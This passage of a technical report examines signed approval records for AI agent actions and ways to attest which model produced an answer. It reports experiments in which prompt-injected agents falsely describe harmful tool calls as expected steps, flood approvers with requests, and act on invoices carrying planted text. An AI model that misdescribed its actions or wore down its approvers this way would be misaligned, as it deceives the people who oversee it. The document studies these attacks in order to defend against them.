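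ASU keeps the agent's explanation out of the signed data, so the explanation can't affect what executes, but the receipt also can't show what the agent told the controller. Schrock's draft instead lets the signed context include the agent's reason for asking a person. The agent picks one of six categories, such as an irreversible action or an unusually large amount, and may add up to 280 characters of text. The draft treats this as the agent's claim, not as proof of its real reason. Signing it is useful in a dispute because an auditor can later see whether a false reason accompanied the request. When the policy requires several approvers, each must sign the same reason.

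### Putting the display into the signed record

A rule about how a phone must behave leaves no evidence that the phone obeyed it. Schrock states that checking an ordinary receipt doesn't prove that a faithful rendering reached a person. The draft therefore offers *presentation binding*, an optional addition that a company's policy can require. The signed context then contains a *display digest* next to the action digest:

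- t = Render(action object)
- display digest = SHA-256(t)
- c = SHA-256(JCS(authorization context)), where the context contains both digests

One of the draft's three versions requires a fixed rendering procedure that always produces the same text from the same action. The verifier runs the procedure, checks both digests and verifies a separate proof from the signing program, using a key it obtained independently.

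| Result | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| display-unbound | The policy requires evidence of the display, and the record has none that the verifier accepts |
| display-mismatch | The recomputed display digest or the action differs |
| display-untrusted | The evidence is malformed or of an unknown kind, or it verifies only under a key that the verifier didn't choose |

The display digest is weak evidence without the separate proof. Anyone who has the action object can run the rendering procedure, so a compromised page could put the correct digest into the context while showing the controller something else. The proof adds a statement from the program responsible for the display, and its value as evidence depends on how independent that program is from the agent.

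Presentation binding can settle disputes about wording. If the controller says that the card left out the currency, the auditor can reproduce the text and find "USD" in it, or find that the company used a faulty template. But Schrock says that a successful check doesn't prove that the text became pixels on the screen, that the operating system and display were sound, or that the controller understood or legally consented to the action. Even if the phone photographed its own screen, the photograph would show only that the text appeared.

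### The Verifiable Action Card

A trusted card can also appear on the machine where the agent works. Irshad and colleagues built one for a browser that an agent operates. Just before the agent submits a web form, trusted code reads the form's actual destination, recipient and amount. It displays them in the browser's own frame, which web pages can't write to, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button. The code also compares these details with the user's typed instruction, so the card can warn about a recipient or amount that the user never mentioned.

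| | Verifiable Action Card | ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Where the card appears | The browser's frame, on the same machine | A page on the user's phone |
| Source of its text | The web form about to be sent | The stored action descriptor |
| Recipients | One | All |
| Comparison with the user's request | Automatic | Left to the approver |
| Check at execution | Main details, such as recipient and amount | Digest of every argument |
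| Approver's signature | None | Passkey signature over the digest |

The automatic comparison saves the approver some work, but it relies on matching text and can miss a paraphrase. The browser card is much weaker as later evidence because it leaves a log entry on the user's computer, with no signature for a third party to check.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on local web pages with 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate tasks. The same browser agent ran with different language models, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the harmful submission reached the server:

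| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Dialog based on the page's own label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

These figures come from 293 trials across all the designs tested. The finding that the ordinary dialog barely helped is convincing, because a page that disguises a transfer as "Save draft" also supplies the words in the dialog.

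The zero was measured with a simulated approver that refused every action the card marked as high risk, so it shows that no attack got past both the warning and the check at execution. It doesn't measure how often a person would heed the warning. The 72% also depends on an assumption, because the simulated approver for the ordinary dialog refused only if the dialog named an alarming action that wasn't part of the task. Several models had few trials, and one had seven.

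### Testing an agent that lies

Kodathala and colleagues ran a larger comparison using AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and chat tasks while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. The researchers replayed the benchmark's tool calls through their gateway and inserted the harmful calls before the last important step of the user's task. This gave 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, based on 26 planted instructions. The compromised agent always described the harmful call as the step the user expected.

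The comparison used two simulated approvers. One checks everything on the card against the task's requirements, and the other believes the agent's text whenever it is visible.

| Simulated approver | Card written by the agent | Trusted card | Trusted card without the agent's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

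Each value is the share of attacks that succeeded. For the careful approver, the 95% confidence interval is 0.42 to 0.65 with the agent's card and 0.00 to 0.11 with the trusted card. The attacks that still succeeded with the trusted card (a share of 0.03) were all actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone, such as fetching a web page. This approver is better than any person, so 0.03 is close to the best result a trusted card could achieve under this policy.

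In the second row, an accurate card did not protect an approver who relied on the explanation below it. For a $2.4 million transfer, leaving out the explanation seems safer, even if the controller then has to look up the reason for the payment elsewhere.

### Language models as approvers

Some agent products already let a language model approve actions, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests in three versions: with only the agent's description, with the trusted card, and with the trusted card but without the agent's explanation. Each model judged every version of each item four times, for 6,120 decisions in total.

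The models caught 30% of the attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card, and all 15 models improved. In the blind-copy example, all 15 approved the email when they saw only the description and refused it when they saw the card. One model's output justified the approval with "The action matches the user's request exactly", which was true of the description it was shown.

The kinds of attack help explain the difference. From the agent's description alone, the models never caught additional recipients, false descriptions or hidden text, because the description contained no trace of them. One attack and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart from the description. But the models caught 96% of look-alike web addresses this way, because the agent repeated the suspicious address. With the trusted card, the models had the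 most trouble with plainly visible changes. They caught 88% of these, and some models accepted a substituted value when it looked plausible.

The card also made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests, whereas they refused none with the description alone. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The researchers had replaced the contents of emails and files with strings such as "<report placeholder>", which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 gave the placeholder as the reason, for instance because the email would send a placeholder instead of the report. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. The flaw doesn't explain the catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. A company should still expect some additional refusals, since a more detailed card gives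 an approver more to object to.

Once these models had the card, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The models behaved much more like the careful simulated approver than the trusting one, but this finding may not carry over to people.

### What is known about people

Neither team tested people, and both name a user study as the next step. The experiments show what information a card makes available and how certain decision rules respond to it, but not how often a tired controller would notice a changed account number.

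Irshad and colleagues cite decades of studies on security warnings, which found that warnings fail when people don't understand them or have grown used to them, and work better when they are clear, specific and accurate. Those studies mostly concern people's own risky steps, such as opening a dangerous website. Someone who approves an agent's action may know much less about it, because they didn't start it and the card may be all they see.

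In the Bybit case, several experienced signers approved the wrong request with a great deal of money at stake. The case doesn't show whether a readable card would help, because their devices probably never showed them one. A useful study would give people both kinds of card during ordinary work, with rare attacks among many harmless requests. It would also count how often they refuse harmless requests, since people won't keep using a card for long if it stops them from working.

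### Whether a second screen helps

The AgentDojo comparisons, like the scripted ones, showed no measurable gain from putting the card on a phone, because Kodathala and colleagues never compromised the local display. A second device did not protect the Bybit signers, who had hardware wallets in addition to their computers. A separate device protects what the approver sees only if it produces readable text from the action on its own. ASU's phone page comes from the gateway, so if someone alters the page there, as the attackers did at Safe, the phone will also display the false card. The phone protects against a compromised agent, but protecting against a compromised gateway requires a device or browser that renders the action itself.

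### Flooding and approval fatigue

A compromised agent can keep asking until the approver makes a mistake. Let p be the chance that the approver lets one harmful card through, and assume that the decisions are independent. After k harmful cards, the chance of at least one false approval is:

- P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the approver misses 20% of harmful cards, thirty attempts almost guarantee that at least one is approved, and three attempts still give a 49% chance. To keep the risk below 5% with three attempts, the approver would have to miss fewer than 1.7% of harmful cards.

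The experiments gave similar figures. Kodathala and colleagues had the agent make up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Without limits, at least one succeeded in every session. ASU's default policy shows one card at a time, allows at most six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With such limits, flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60% of sessions, depending on the settings. The exact figures rest on assumed error rates, but the formula shows why limits can't solve the problem while each card carries a substantial risk. For large payments, a gateway could block the agent after a single refusal until someone has looked into the request. None of the seven runtimes whose flood protection the researchers could measure had any limit.

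*Approval fatigue* can also build up without an attack, as people grow careless after many harmless requests. The researchers modeled this by making each prompt in a session of ten tasks raise the chance that the approver says yes to the next one. Under their central assumption:

| When the gateway asks | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
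| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

In the last row, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt. Fewer prompts made the approver more careful but let more attacks bypass the approver. The ranking of the policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a company can't use the table to choose a policy. The table shows that the number of prompts is a poor measure of safety, and that a policy should reserve prompts for actions that could do serious harm.

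### Proof of a signature and proof of consent

The experiments test particular attacks. Kodathala and colleagues also used the protocol analyzer Tamarin to check whether any sequence of messages could defeat the design. In their model, the agent chooses every tool call and every word of explanation, sees all the gateway's answers and all signatures, and can send anything to the gateway in any number of sessions. The researchers state each desired property as a claim about all possible runs, and Tamarin either proves the claim or finds a run that violates it. Tamarin gave the expected result for all 53 claims, which cover ASU and several weaker designs.

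Three assumptions do much of the work:

1. The approver decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
2. Only the person who holds the device can enrol the first key for an approver.
3. The page shows the card that belongs to the challenge it gives the authenticator.

The researchers dropped each assumption separately and left the rest of the model unchanged:

| Dropped assumption | What fails | What still holds |
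|---|---|---|
| Approver reads the trusted part | The person approved the action that ran | The authenticator signed the digest of that action |
| Only the approver can enrol the first key | Both of these statements | No approval works twice |
| Page is honest | The person approved the action that ran | The authenticator signed the digest of that action |

If the first assumption fails, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while the action pays 500 to an attacker. The approver believes the description and taps, and the signature correctly covers the payment of 500. If the second fails, the agent can enrol its own key under the approver's name and approve actions without a person. If the third fails, the page can show one card and have the authenticator sign the challenge for another, which is close to what happened at Bybit.

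People often confuse proof that a key signed something with proof that the key's holder saw and approved it. The receiving bank can use the public key to check that the controller's key made the signature, but the signature can't show whether the page accurately displayed what was being signed or what the controller read. Vendors who promise non-repudiation usually have evidence only about the key, but want customers to believe it also proves what the person approved.

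The proofs cover a simplified model of the protocol, not the 5,600 lines of code that implement the gateway. They assume that different actions always produce different cards, an assumption the researchers checked with automated tests. They also don't cover free text that a standing approval allows to vary.

Suppose the controller admits to the signature but says that the phone showed the supplier's usual account. The bank can rule out a forged signature. To establish what the phone showed, it needs evidence from the day of the approval, such as a display digest with a proof from an independent signing program, or a reliable record of the page's code. The controller may also have read the account number that was signed without noticing that it had changed, and no record of the display could distinguish that from informed consent.

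## Stating which model decided, and who can sign the statement

Suppose the card showed the right account number, and the controller approved the transfer partly because the card also listed a low fraud rating. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company will ask which model gave that rating. A record that reads "model M rated transfer 8841 low risk" can be true and validly signed but still mislead, because the name M does not specify most of what shaped the rating.

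### What the statement must specify

Let M be a language model that the company uses through a provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model. M receives the transfer and the supplier's invoice and answers with a rating and reasons. In each row below, the record leaves out one field and remains true:

| Missing field | How the true record misleads | Who can observe the field |
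|---|---|---|
| Weights or exact version | The provider moved the name M to a new model last week, and the company had tested only the old one | Provider |
| Numerical precision | The provider ran a compressed copy that misses some frauds the full model catches | Provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions told M to treat existing suppliers as safe | Provider, and the company for its own part |
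| Input | M received the amount and the payee's name but not the invoice | Provider and company |
| Tools | M had no access to the supplier database, so it could not find out that the account was new | The company's harness |
| Sampling settings | The settings made M's answers vary at random, and most runs would have given "high risk" | Provider |
| Output | The full answer was "low risk if someone has confirmed the new account by phone" | Provider and company |
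| Time | M gave the rating before the supplier's bank details changed | Provider and company |
| Later rewriting or policy check | A company rule releases every payment to this supplier, whatever M answers | The component that applied the rule |

Several of these gaps also let a provider save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a client can't detect from the text of an answer if the provider makes them rarely enough. They include using a smaller model at busy times, lowering numerical precision, shortening the context, substituting a cheaper hidden prompt, reducing reasoning, and reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier request. The paper's definition of a model's configuration therefore also includes the tokenizer, the request templates, and the stopping rule.

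A model name identifies these details only if the provider keeps them fixed under that name. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on signed model responses, recommends naming an exact snapshot rather than an alias that the provider can point to another model. If several variants share a name, a signature over that name shows at most that one of them answered.

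No single party can observe every field. The provider can't tell whether the database results in a request came from a real database, and the company can't see the weights. A complete attestation therefore needs at least two signers, unless one vouches for something it didn't observe. If the company asks M ten times and keeps the only "low risk" answer, all nine fields can still be accurate, so the record should also state how many times the company asked. The provider is in a better position to count than the company, which chose the answer.

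### The model's output and the decision

Model M produces text, the harness extracts a rating from that text, and the company's policy engine compares the rating with a threshold to decide whether to allow the payment. "Model M approved the transfer" merges two events that need separate records. One record should state that M produced this output from this input, and the other that the policy engine allowed this action under this version of the rules.

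*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a format for the policy engine's record. Like Schrock's, it is an individual draft by someone whose company works on the scheme. Each receipt records the tool, the time, the signer's identifier and the result, which is "allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval". It can also include a digest of the policy. A "require_approval" receipt shows only that the engine held the action for a person, and a later receipt records the outcome. Another type of receipt distinguishes a refusal by the agent from a block by external policy, so an auditor doesn't credit the model with caution that came from the company's rules.

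The receipt can include a hash that lets auditors match records from two policy engines. This hash covers the agent, the type of action, the permissions the action requires and the time, but not the amount or the payee, so it can't replace the action digest. An optional digest of the tool's input can cover those two details.

The policy engine may also list the evidence behind its decision and name an authority for each item. Farley warns that the list is still the engine's own claim, even if an item names the authority's key. An item counts as independent support only if the authority signed it, the signature verifies, the verifier obtained the authority's key from outside the receipt, and the verifier knows that the engine's owner doesn't control that key. Without the last condition, the engine could support its own decision by signing with a second key.

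In the wire example, M's provider could sign that M answered "low risk". But the company decided that "low risk" is good enough for a $2.4 million payment, and only the policy engine's signature can cover that step.

### What a model writes about itself

Asking M to identify itself produces no evidence, because any person or other model can write "I am M, version 4", and a system prompt can instruct any model to use that name. M also has no built-in way to inspect its own weights file, so even a correct answer only reflects its training or its instructions. A tool that signs M's messages wouldn't help, because it would only be signing M's claim.

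Many API responses also contain a field with the model's name. The responding server fills in this field and may belong to a reseller rather than the company that made the model. Flores describes the results as ordinary: a router between client and provider can pass a request to a cheaper model and bill for the one the client selected. If the parties later disagree, whoever controlled the pipeline has the only account of what happened.

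### Evidence of substitution

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such names are wrong among *shadow APIs*. These services resell access to well-known models, often in regions the official provider doesn't serve, without documenting where they send requests. Starting from the code of papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, the researchers found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers.

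They audited three of the services between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. For each of eight models, they sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one on sale:

| Model on sale | Closest match | Cases |
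|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which lacks the extended reasoning | 2 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another release of the same line | 1 |

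Only the first four rows, covering six cases, look like a cheaper model sold under a better model's name. The other five may have other causes, such as careless routing. Those five would still make an attestation false, and a company that tuned its fraud threshold on one model can't assume the threshold suits a newer one.

A fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the hidden model but, as Zhang and colleagues stress, doesn't prove it. On endpoints they built, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 flags. The result applies to these three services in late 2025 and doesn't give a rate for the other 14 or for official APIs, which served as the baseline.

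Customers may not notice when a service substitutes another model. On a test of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the official GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, although the gap was much wider on competition mathematics (3.3% against 14.4%). Price didn't reliably indicate a substitution either, since one service charged the full official rate for a "GPT-5" that matched GLM-4-9B.

The audit also shows why the name alone isn't enough. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini-2.5-flash, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official API. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, the statement "Gemini-2.5-flash gave this answer" would be true but misleading about the answer's quality.

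### AEX: signing the request and the response

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites this audit as a reason to add signatures to existing APIs. AEX (Attestation EXtension) leaves the ordinary request and response as they are and adds one field to each. The party that signs is the *issuer*, which may be the provider or a trusted gateway. For a response that arrives in one piece, the exchange works as follows:

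1. The client adds an attestation field to its request. The field can contain a nonce, a list of the request fields to bind, and a flag that makes attestation compulsory. If the flag is set, a service that can't sign must return an error.
2. The issuer hashes the selected fields in canonical form, together with the binding rule and the nonce. The result is the request commitment r.
3. The model produces its response as usual, and the issuer hashes the complete response object.
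4. The issuer signs an object that contains both hashes and attaches it to the response.
5. The client recomputes both hashes from its own copies, fetches the issuer's public key from a fixed address on the issuer's site, and verifies the signature.

As with approval records, the client must decide beforehand whose keys to trust. Otherwise, a reseller could sign false claims with its own key and pass every test.

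The bound fields need to include the model's name. If the company binds only the text of the conversation, a gateway can replace M with a cheaper model in the request without changing r. AEX can also record that a field was absent, so that a gateway can't add one unnoticed, such as a limit on the length of the answer.

Many APIs stream a response in small pieces while the model is still producing it. AEX links these pieces in a hash chain. In the formulas, labels and separators are left out, and e is the hash of the request that the service actually executed, which equals r if nobody changed it:

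- Hᵢ = SHA-256(i ‖ JCS(piece i))
- chain₀ = SHA-256(r ‖ e)
- chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

The issuer signs the final value with the last piece. Removing, adding or reordering any piece changes that value, and if the stream stops early, the final signature is missing. Suppose M's answer is "The payee is an existing supplier. However, its account changed two days ago." If a harness receives only the first sentence, the fragment is genuine but dangerous to act on, and the harness should not act on it without the final signature. The issuer can also sign intermediate values, called checkpoints, so the client can verify the beginning of a stream before the rest arrives.

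Companies often place gateways between their software and the model. These gateways legitimately change requests and responses, for example by adding company rules to the prompt or removing personal data from the answer. In AEX, a trusted gateway signs a receipt for each change, containing the hashes from before and after the change. For requests, the receipts must form an unbroken chain from r to e. For responses, the chain runs from an output hash signed by the original source to the hash of what the client received. AEX forbids checkpoints on rewritten streams because a signed beginning of the original doesn't verify the beginning of the new version.

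If the gateway deleted M's warning about the new account, the receipts would show that this gateway changed the answer, but not what it removed. Guan states that AEX doesn't show whether a rewrite was reasonable. It also doesn't reveal undeclared hidden prompts or prove which weights ran. If the response includes a model name, the signature covers it like any other field.

The prototype ran on one machine with a simulated provider. All 100 timed exchanges passed verification, and the median verification time was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. These results show that AEX is practical to program and runs with little overhead. It has not been tested between independent companies.

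### Signing each response with a key tied to the weights

A model attestation also needs to identify M more precisely than a name does. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. The draft, another individual one, reached its expiry date on October 2, 2026. It requires the provider to hash the model's weights and, at deployment, to sign a record that links this hash to a new signing key. That key then signs every response:

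| Signed item | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Hash of the output | The exact answer |
| Model name, version and weight hash | Which model the signer claims to have used |
| Deployment and key identifiers | Which running copy answered |
| Hash of the request | Which question the answer belongs to |
| Time, nonce and sequence number | When it answered, and protection against reuse |

The weight hash also covers one kind of change in precision, because a compressed copy of the weights has different bytes. If the model is closed, the company can't recompute the hash because it doesn't have the weights, but it can compare today's hash with the one from the day it tested M. A difference would show that the provider had declared a new version.

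The list leaves out sampling settings and tools. The draft defines the request hash as a hash of the "input prompt" but does not specify whether that includes the provider's hidden instructions. The client has to rebuild the signed data from the response and its headers, but the listed headers omit the version and the deployment identifier, so the client must get these elsewhere. More fundamentally, whoever holds the key can sign any weight hash. Linking the key to the computation requires other evidence, such as an attestation from trusted hardware, and the deployment record has a field for this attestation.

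### Whether providers sign ordinary responses today

Sharif claimed in March 2026 that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that binds them to a model version and its training data. Flores complained more broadly in August that a served response carries no verifiable statement of what produced it. In contrast, *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), a draft on the IETF's site, claims that its signed tool calls and model attestations were in production use in June.

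All three authors are promoting their own designs, and none of their statements is a survey of the large providers' products. The statements suggest that signed responses are at best uncommon, but they don't prove that no major provider offers them. A company should ask its provider for the exact signed fields and the published key. An encrypted connection to the provider's server isn't a substitute, because it protects a response in transit but leaves no signature that the company can show later.

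### When the provider signs its own claim

The main objection to all these schemes is that the provider signs a statement about its own conduct. Song calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A provider that runs a cheaper model can sign a statement naming the more expensive one, and the signature will still verify.

Flores accepts this and argues that signatures still constrain everyone else. Take a router that receives a request for M and sends it to a cheaper model from the same provider. If the provider signs every response, the router has three choices:

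- It can remove the signature. The client will notice, provided that it knows the provider's published policy of signing everything.
- It can forge a signature for M, which it can't do without the provider's key.
- It can pass on the genuine signature, which names the cheaper model.

The client's software still has to compare the signed model name with the one it requested, because the draft's model check confirms only that the provider is registered to serve the named model. The software must also take the provider's identity from its own settings, or a different provider's valid signature would pass.

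A router could replace the client's question, obtain a validly signed answer to the new one, and present it as the answer to the original. Comparing the signed hash of the request with a hash of the original question exposes the change. Flores treats a mismatch as something to report rather than a reason to refuse, because gateways often add instructions for good reasons. For a $2.4 million transfer, it would be safer not to use the rating until someone can explain the difference.

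These checks would have exposed a small open model sold as GPT-5 by resellers in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, if OpenAI had signed its responses and clients had required its signature. They might also have exposed a reseller that lowered the reasoning setting, since that would change the request the official provider received.

The second part of the reply concerns the provider itself. A provider that signed "M, version 4" can't easily claim a year later that version 3 gave the disputed rating. If a leaked deployment log shows that version 3 was running, the company holds a signed false statement, which is much better evidence than its memory of a name on a web page. A simple model shows how far this deters cheating. Let n be the number of responses, s the saving on each, p the chance that someone discovers the substitution, and L the provider's loss if that happens. Substitution then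 pays if:

- n × s > p × L

Signing can raise L, because a signed falsehood is harder to excuse. It doesn't raise p, and Flores says the draft offers no way to detect a false model name. If nobody outside the provider can tell the two models apart, the signature is a weak deterrent.

The provider may also be able to withdraw its statement. Under the draft, reporting a key as compromised invalidates everything the key ever signed, and an outsider can't tell whether the report is true. Flores therefore advises clients to save the result of each check with the published list of keys they used. Sharif promises that a provider can't deny a signed output, but the same draft tells clients to reject signatures from a revoked key, and the provider decides when to revoke. The promise therefore holds only if the client keeps evidence that the key was valid when it signed the output.

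The objection is strongest when the provider is the suspect, and much weaker when the dispute concerns a router, a reseller or the company's own harness. In the wire example, the company might blame M's provider for a bad rating that the company's harness had altered. The provider's signature would then support the provider, and the company could check the hashes against its copies of the request and response.

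### A correct attestation for a bad decision

Suppose someone has planted text in the supplier's invoice to get automated readers to rate it low risk. M processes the invoice and outputs "low risk". The provider correctly signs the version, settings, input hash and output, and the policy engine correctly signs that it allowed the payment under the current rules. The company then pays a thief, even though the record correctly attributes the rating to M.

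The attestation is accurate, because nobody changed the request or the response after the company sent M the invoice. Guan lists factual correctness among the things AEX doesn't prove, and Flores asks developers to present a valid signature as evidence of attribution, not of correctness or safety.

Sharif discusses a related weakness, which is that anyone with API access can ask the model for particular words and receive a genuine signature over them. A signed "transfer 8841 is low risk" therefore means little without the request that led to it. Binding the input to the output lets a verifier reject answers to unusual requests, but it doesn't catch the text planted in the invoice, because the company sent its standard request.

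If the company kept the request and the invoice, it can use the input hash to prove exactly what M received, and an investigator can find the planted text. The provider can also show that it ran the model the company had chosen. If the company kept only the hash, nobody can recover the invoice from it.

Stopping the payment requires a check that the invoice's author can't influence. The policy engine can compare the account number in the action object with the company's supplier records, and hold any payment to a changed account until someone has called the supplier on a known number. M's rating can add a reason to hold a payment but should never be enough to release one. The planted text could then suppress M's warning, but the payment would still have to pass the account check.

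## Checking that the named model ran

A provider that quietly serves a cheaper model can sign a record that names M. If the company suspects the provider, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's honesty. Protected hardware can report which model it loaded, someone else who has the weights can repeat the computation, or the provider can supply a mathematical proof of the computation. Each method compares the computation with a fixed reference, usually a hash of M's weights or a similar commitment to them, so the company also has to know where that reference came from.

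### Hardware that reports what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) shields a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. For remote attestation, it signs the program's hash (the *measurement*) and the verifier's nonce with a key that only the hardware holds:

- report = Sign(hardware key, Hash(code), nonce)

The report identifies the code, but a model's weights are data that the code loads later. The code therefore has to hash the weights itself and sign the result, which creates a chain of attestations. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built such a chain for language models that work on confidential documents from several parties. Applied to M's fraud rating, it works as follows:

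1. The server starts a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, with an Nvidia GPU in its confidential mode. Both chips can sign reports.
2. Software inside the virtual machine creates a key pair. One hardware report certifies the public key, and the private key stays in protected memory.
3. The software hashes M's weights and signs the hash. The hash includes any adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves.
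4. It hashes and signs the input, here the transfer and the invoice.
5. After M answers, the software signs a hash that covers the system prompt, the attestations from steps 3 and 4, and the output.

With k as the private key from step 2, the chain is:

- σ_model = Sign(k, Hash(weights), nonce)
- σ_input = Sign(k, Hash(input), nonce)
- σ_answer = Sign(k, Hash(system prompt, σ_input, σ_model, output), nonce)

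The last attestation contains the other two, so it becomes invalid if anyone later swaps the weights or the invoice. The design by Duddu and He also includes a model that checks each answer for private data and another that rewrites answers when necessary. Each has its own attestation, linked to σ_answer, so the record shows when the released text isn't M's own.

The attestations add very little work. Duddu and He ran models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on one GPU. Hashing the weights took about a minute, once at startup, and a typical query took two to three seconds. Requesting a hardware report for each attestation added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time, and signing with the key from step 2 added at most 0.005%. The protected mode adds more overhead. Duddu and He cite benchmarks showing less than 7%, while Song quotes a study of the same type of GPU that measured 2.9% with 64 simultaneous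 requests and 15.4% with a single one. A frontier model runs on many GPUs, so its verifier would need reports from all of them.

### What the verifier must know beforehand

A signed report is useful only to a verifier who knows what it should contain. To check M's rating, the company needs six things:

| Item | Where it comes from | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Root keys of the chip makers | Intel and Nvidia | A report could come from a chip that doesn't exist |
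| Expected measurement of the code | A reviewed build of the source code | Genuine hardware could run a program that signs anything |
| Expected hash of the weights | The provider, or anyone who has the weights | The report would identify a model, but not M |
| Firmware status | The chip makers' lists of outdated firmware and revoked keys | The machine could have a known flaw |
| The nonce | The verifier | The report could be an old one |
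| Hash of the system prompt | A commitment that its owner published | The provider could have changed M's instructions |

The code measurement is the easiest of these to underestimate, because the hardware confirms only which program is running. To establish that the weights the program hashes are the ones that produce the answers, someone the company trusts has to read the source code, build it, and confirm that the build has the expected measurement. If the provider keeps its serving software secret, an outside auditor has to do this.

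The company can compute the expected hash of an open model's weights itself, but for a closed model it has only the hash that the provider declared when the company tested M. A match with that declared hash shows that the weights haven't changed since the test, but not that they belong to the model the provider advertises. For a fraud rating, the company may mostly want to know that the weights haven't changed.

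### Who has physical access to the machine

All of this assumes that the hardware key never leaves the chip. Duddu and He trust the chip makers and leave out *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from a chip's physical or timing behavior. But in October 2025, the TEE.fail research project reported that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, and that these keys also undermine attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Someone with an extracted key can sign a report about a program that isn't running, and the report would pass every check in the table until the chip maker learns of the theft and revokes the key.

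The strength of an attestation therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine. It is still good evidence against tampering by network intruders, administrators who never enter the data center, and resellers who rent their servers. It is weaker evidence against tampering by a provider that owns the building, and the provider is the party the company suspects. If an independent cloud operator runs the hardware, the provider would need the operator's help to reach the chips. A standard attestation report identifies a chip but not its location, so the company needs separate evidence of where the machine is.

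### Repeating the computation

A verifier with M's weights and the exact request could run M again and compare the answers. If the verifier required identical text, it would reject many honest runs, because computers round after each floating-point addition. The sum (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on its type and on how many requests it is processing. When two candidates for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

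Fingerprint methods avoid this problem by comparing *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally, instead of the text. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, describes the best-known method, TOPLOC, which works in three steps:

1. The provider records the 128 largest activations in M's final layer, along with their positions. It encodes them compactly and supplies them with the answer. Song gives the size as 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.
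2. The verifier runs the request and the finished answer through its own copy of M. This is much faster than writing the answer, because M can process all the tokens of a known text at once.
3. The verifier compares the two sets of activations and accepts the answer if they differ by less than a threshold τ.

The threshold must satisfy two conditions:

- difference between honest runs < τ < difference caused by a substitution

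A different model usually produces very different activations, so many values of τ would distinguish it from the named model. A compressed copy of the same weights produces similar activations. TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, which according to *DiFR* fails to detect small deviations such as reduced numerical precision. *DiFR*'s own methods do better, and Song reports that they detect 4-bit copies with a score above 0.999, where 1 means that every compressed run looks more suspicious than every honest one.

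A matching fingerprint shows that M would compute these activations when given this text, but not that M wrote the text. If a cheaper model wrote the rating and M only processed it afterwards, the fingerprint would still match. *DiFR* calls this a fundamental limitation of methods that compare internal states. Checking the random choices can close the gap. One common way to sample adds a random number gᵢ to the score zᵢ of each candidate token and picks the largest sum:

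- next token = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + gᵢ)

If the provider derives these random numbers from a seed that the verifier knows, the verifier can recompute every choice. Text from the named model then differs from the recomputed choices only when two candidates are nearly tied, while text from another model should differ much more often.

Clients of closed models usually can't do any of this. They would need the weights, the full context (including the provider's hidden instructions and M's hidden reasoning) and the seed, which Song notes they never have. An auditor with a copy of the weights could check for them, but the provider would have to hand over its most valuable file, and the clients would have to trust the auditor. The Verde scheme has several parties run the same computation and resolves their disagreements. It needs at least one honest party, and Song reports that its special arithmetic slows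 a GPU by 58 to 98%.

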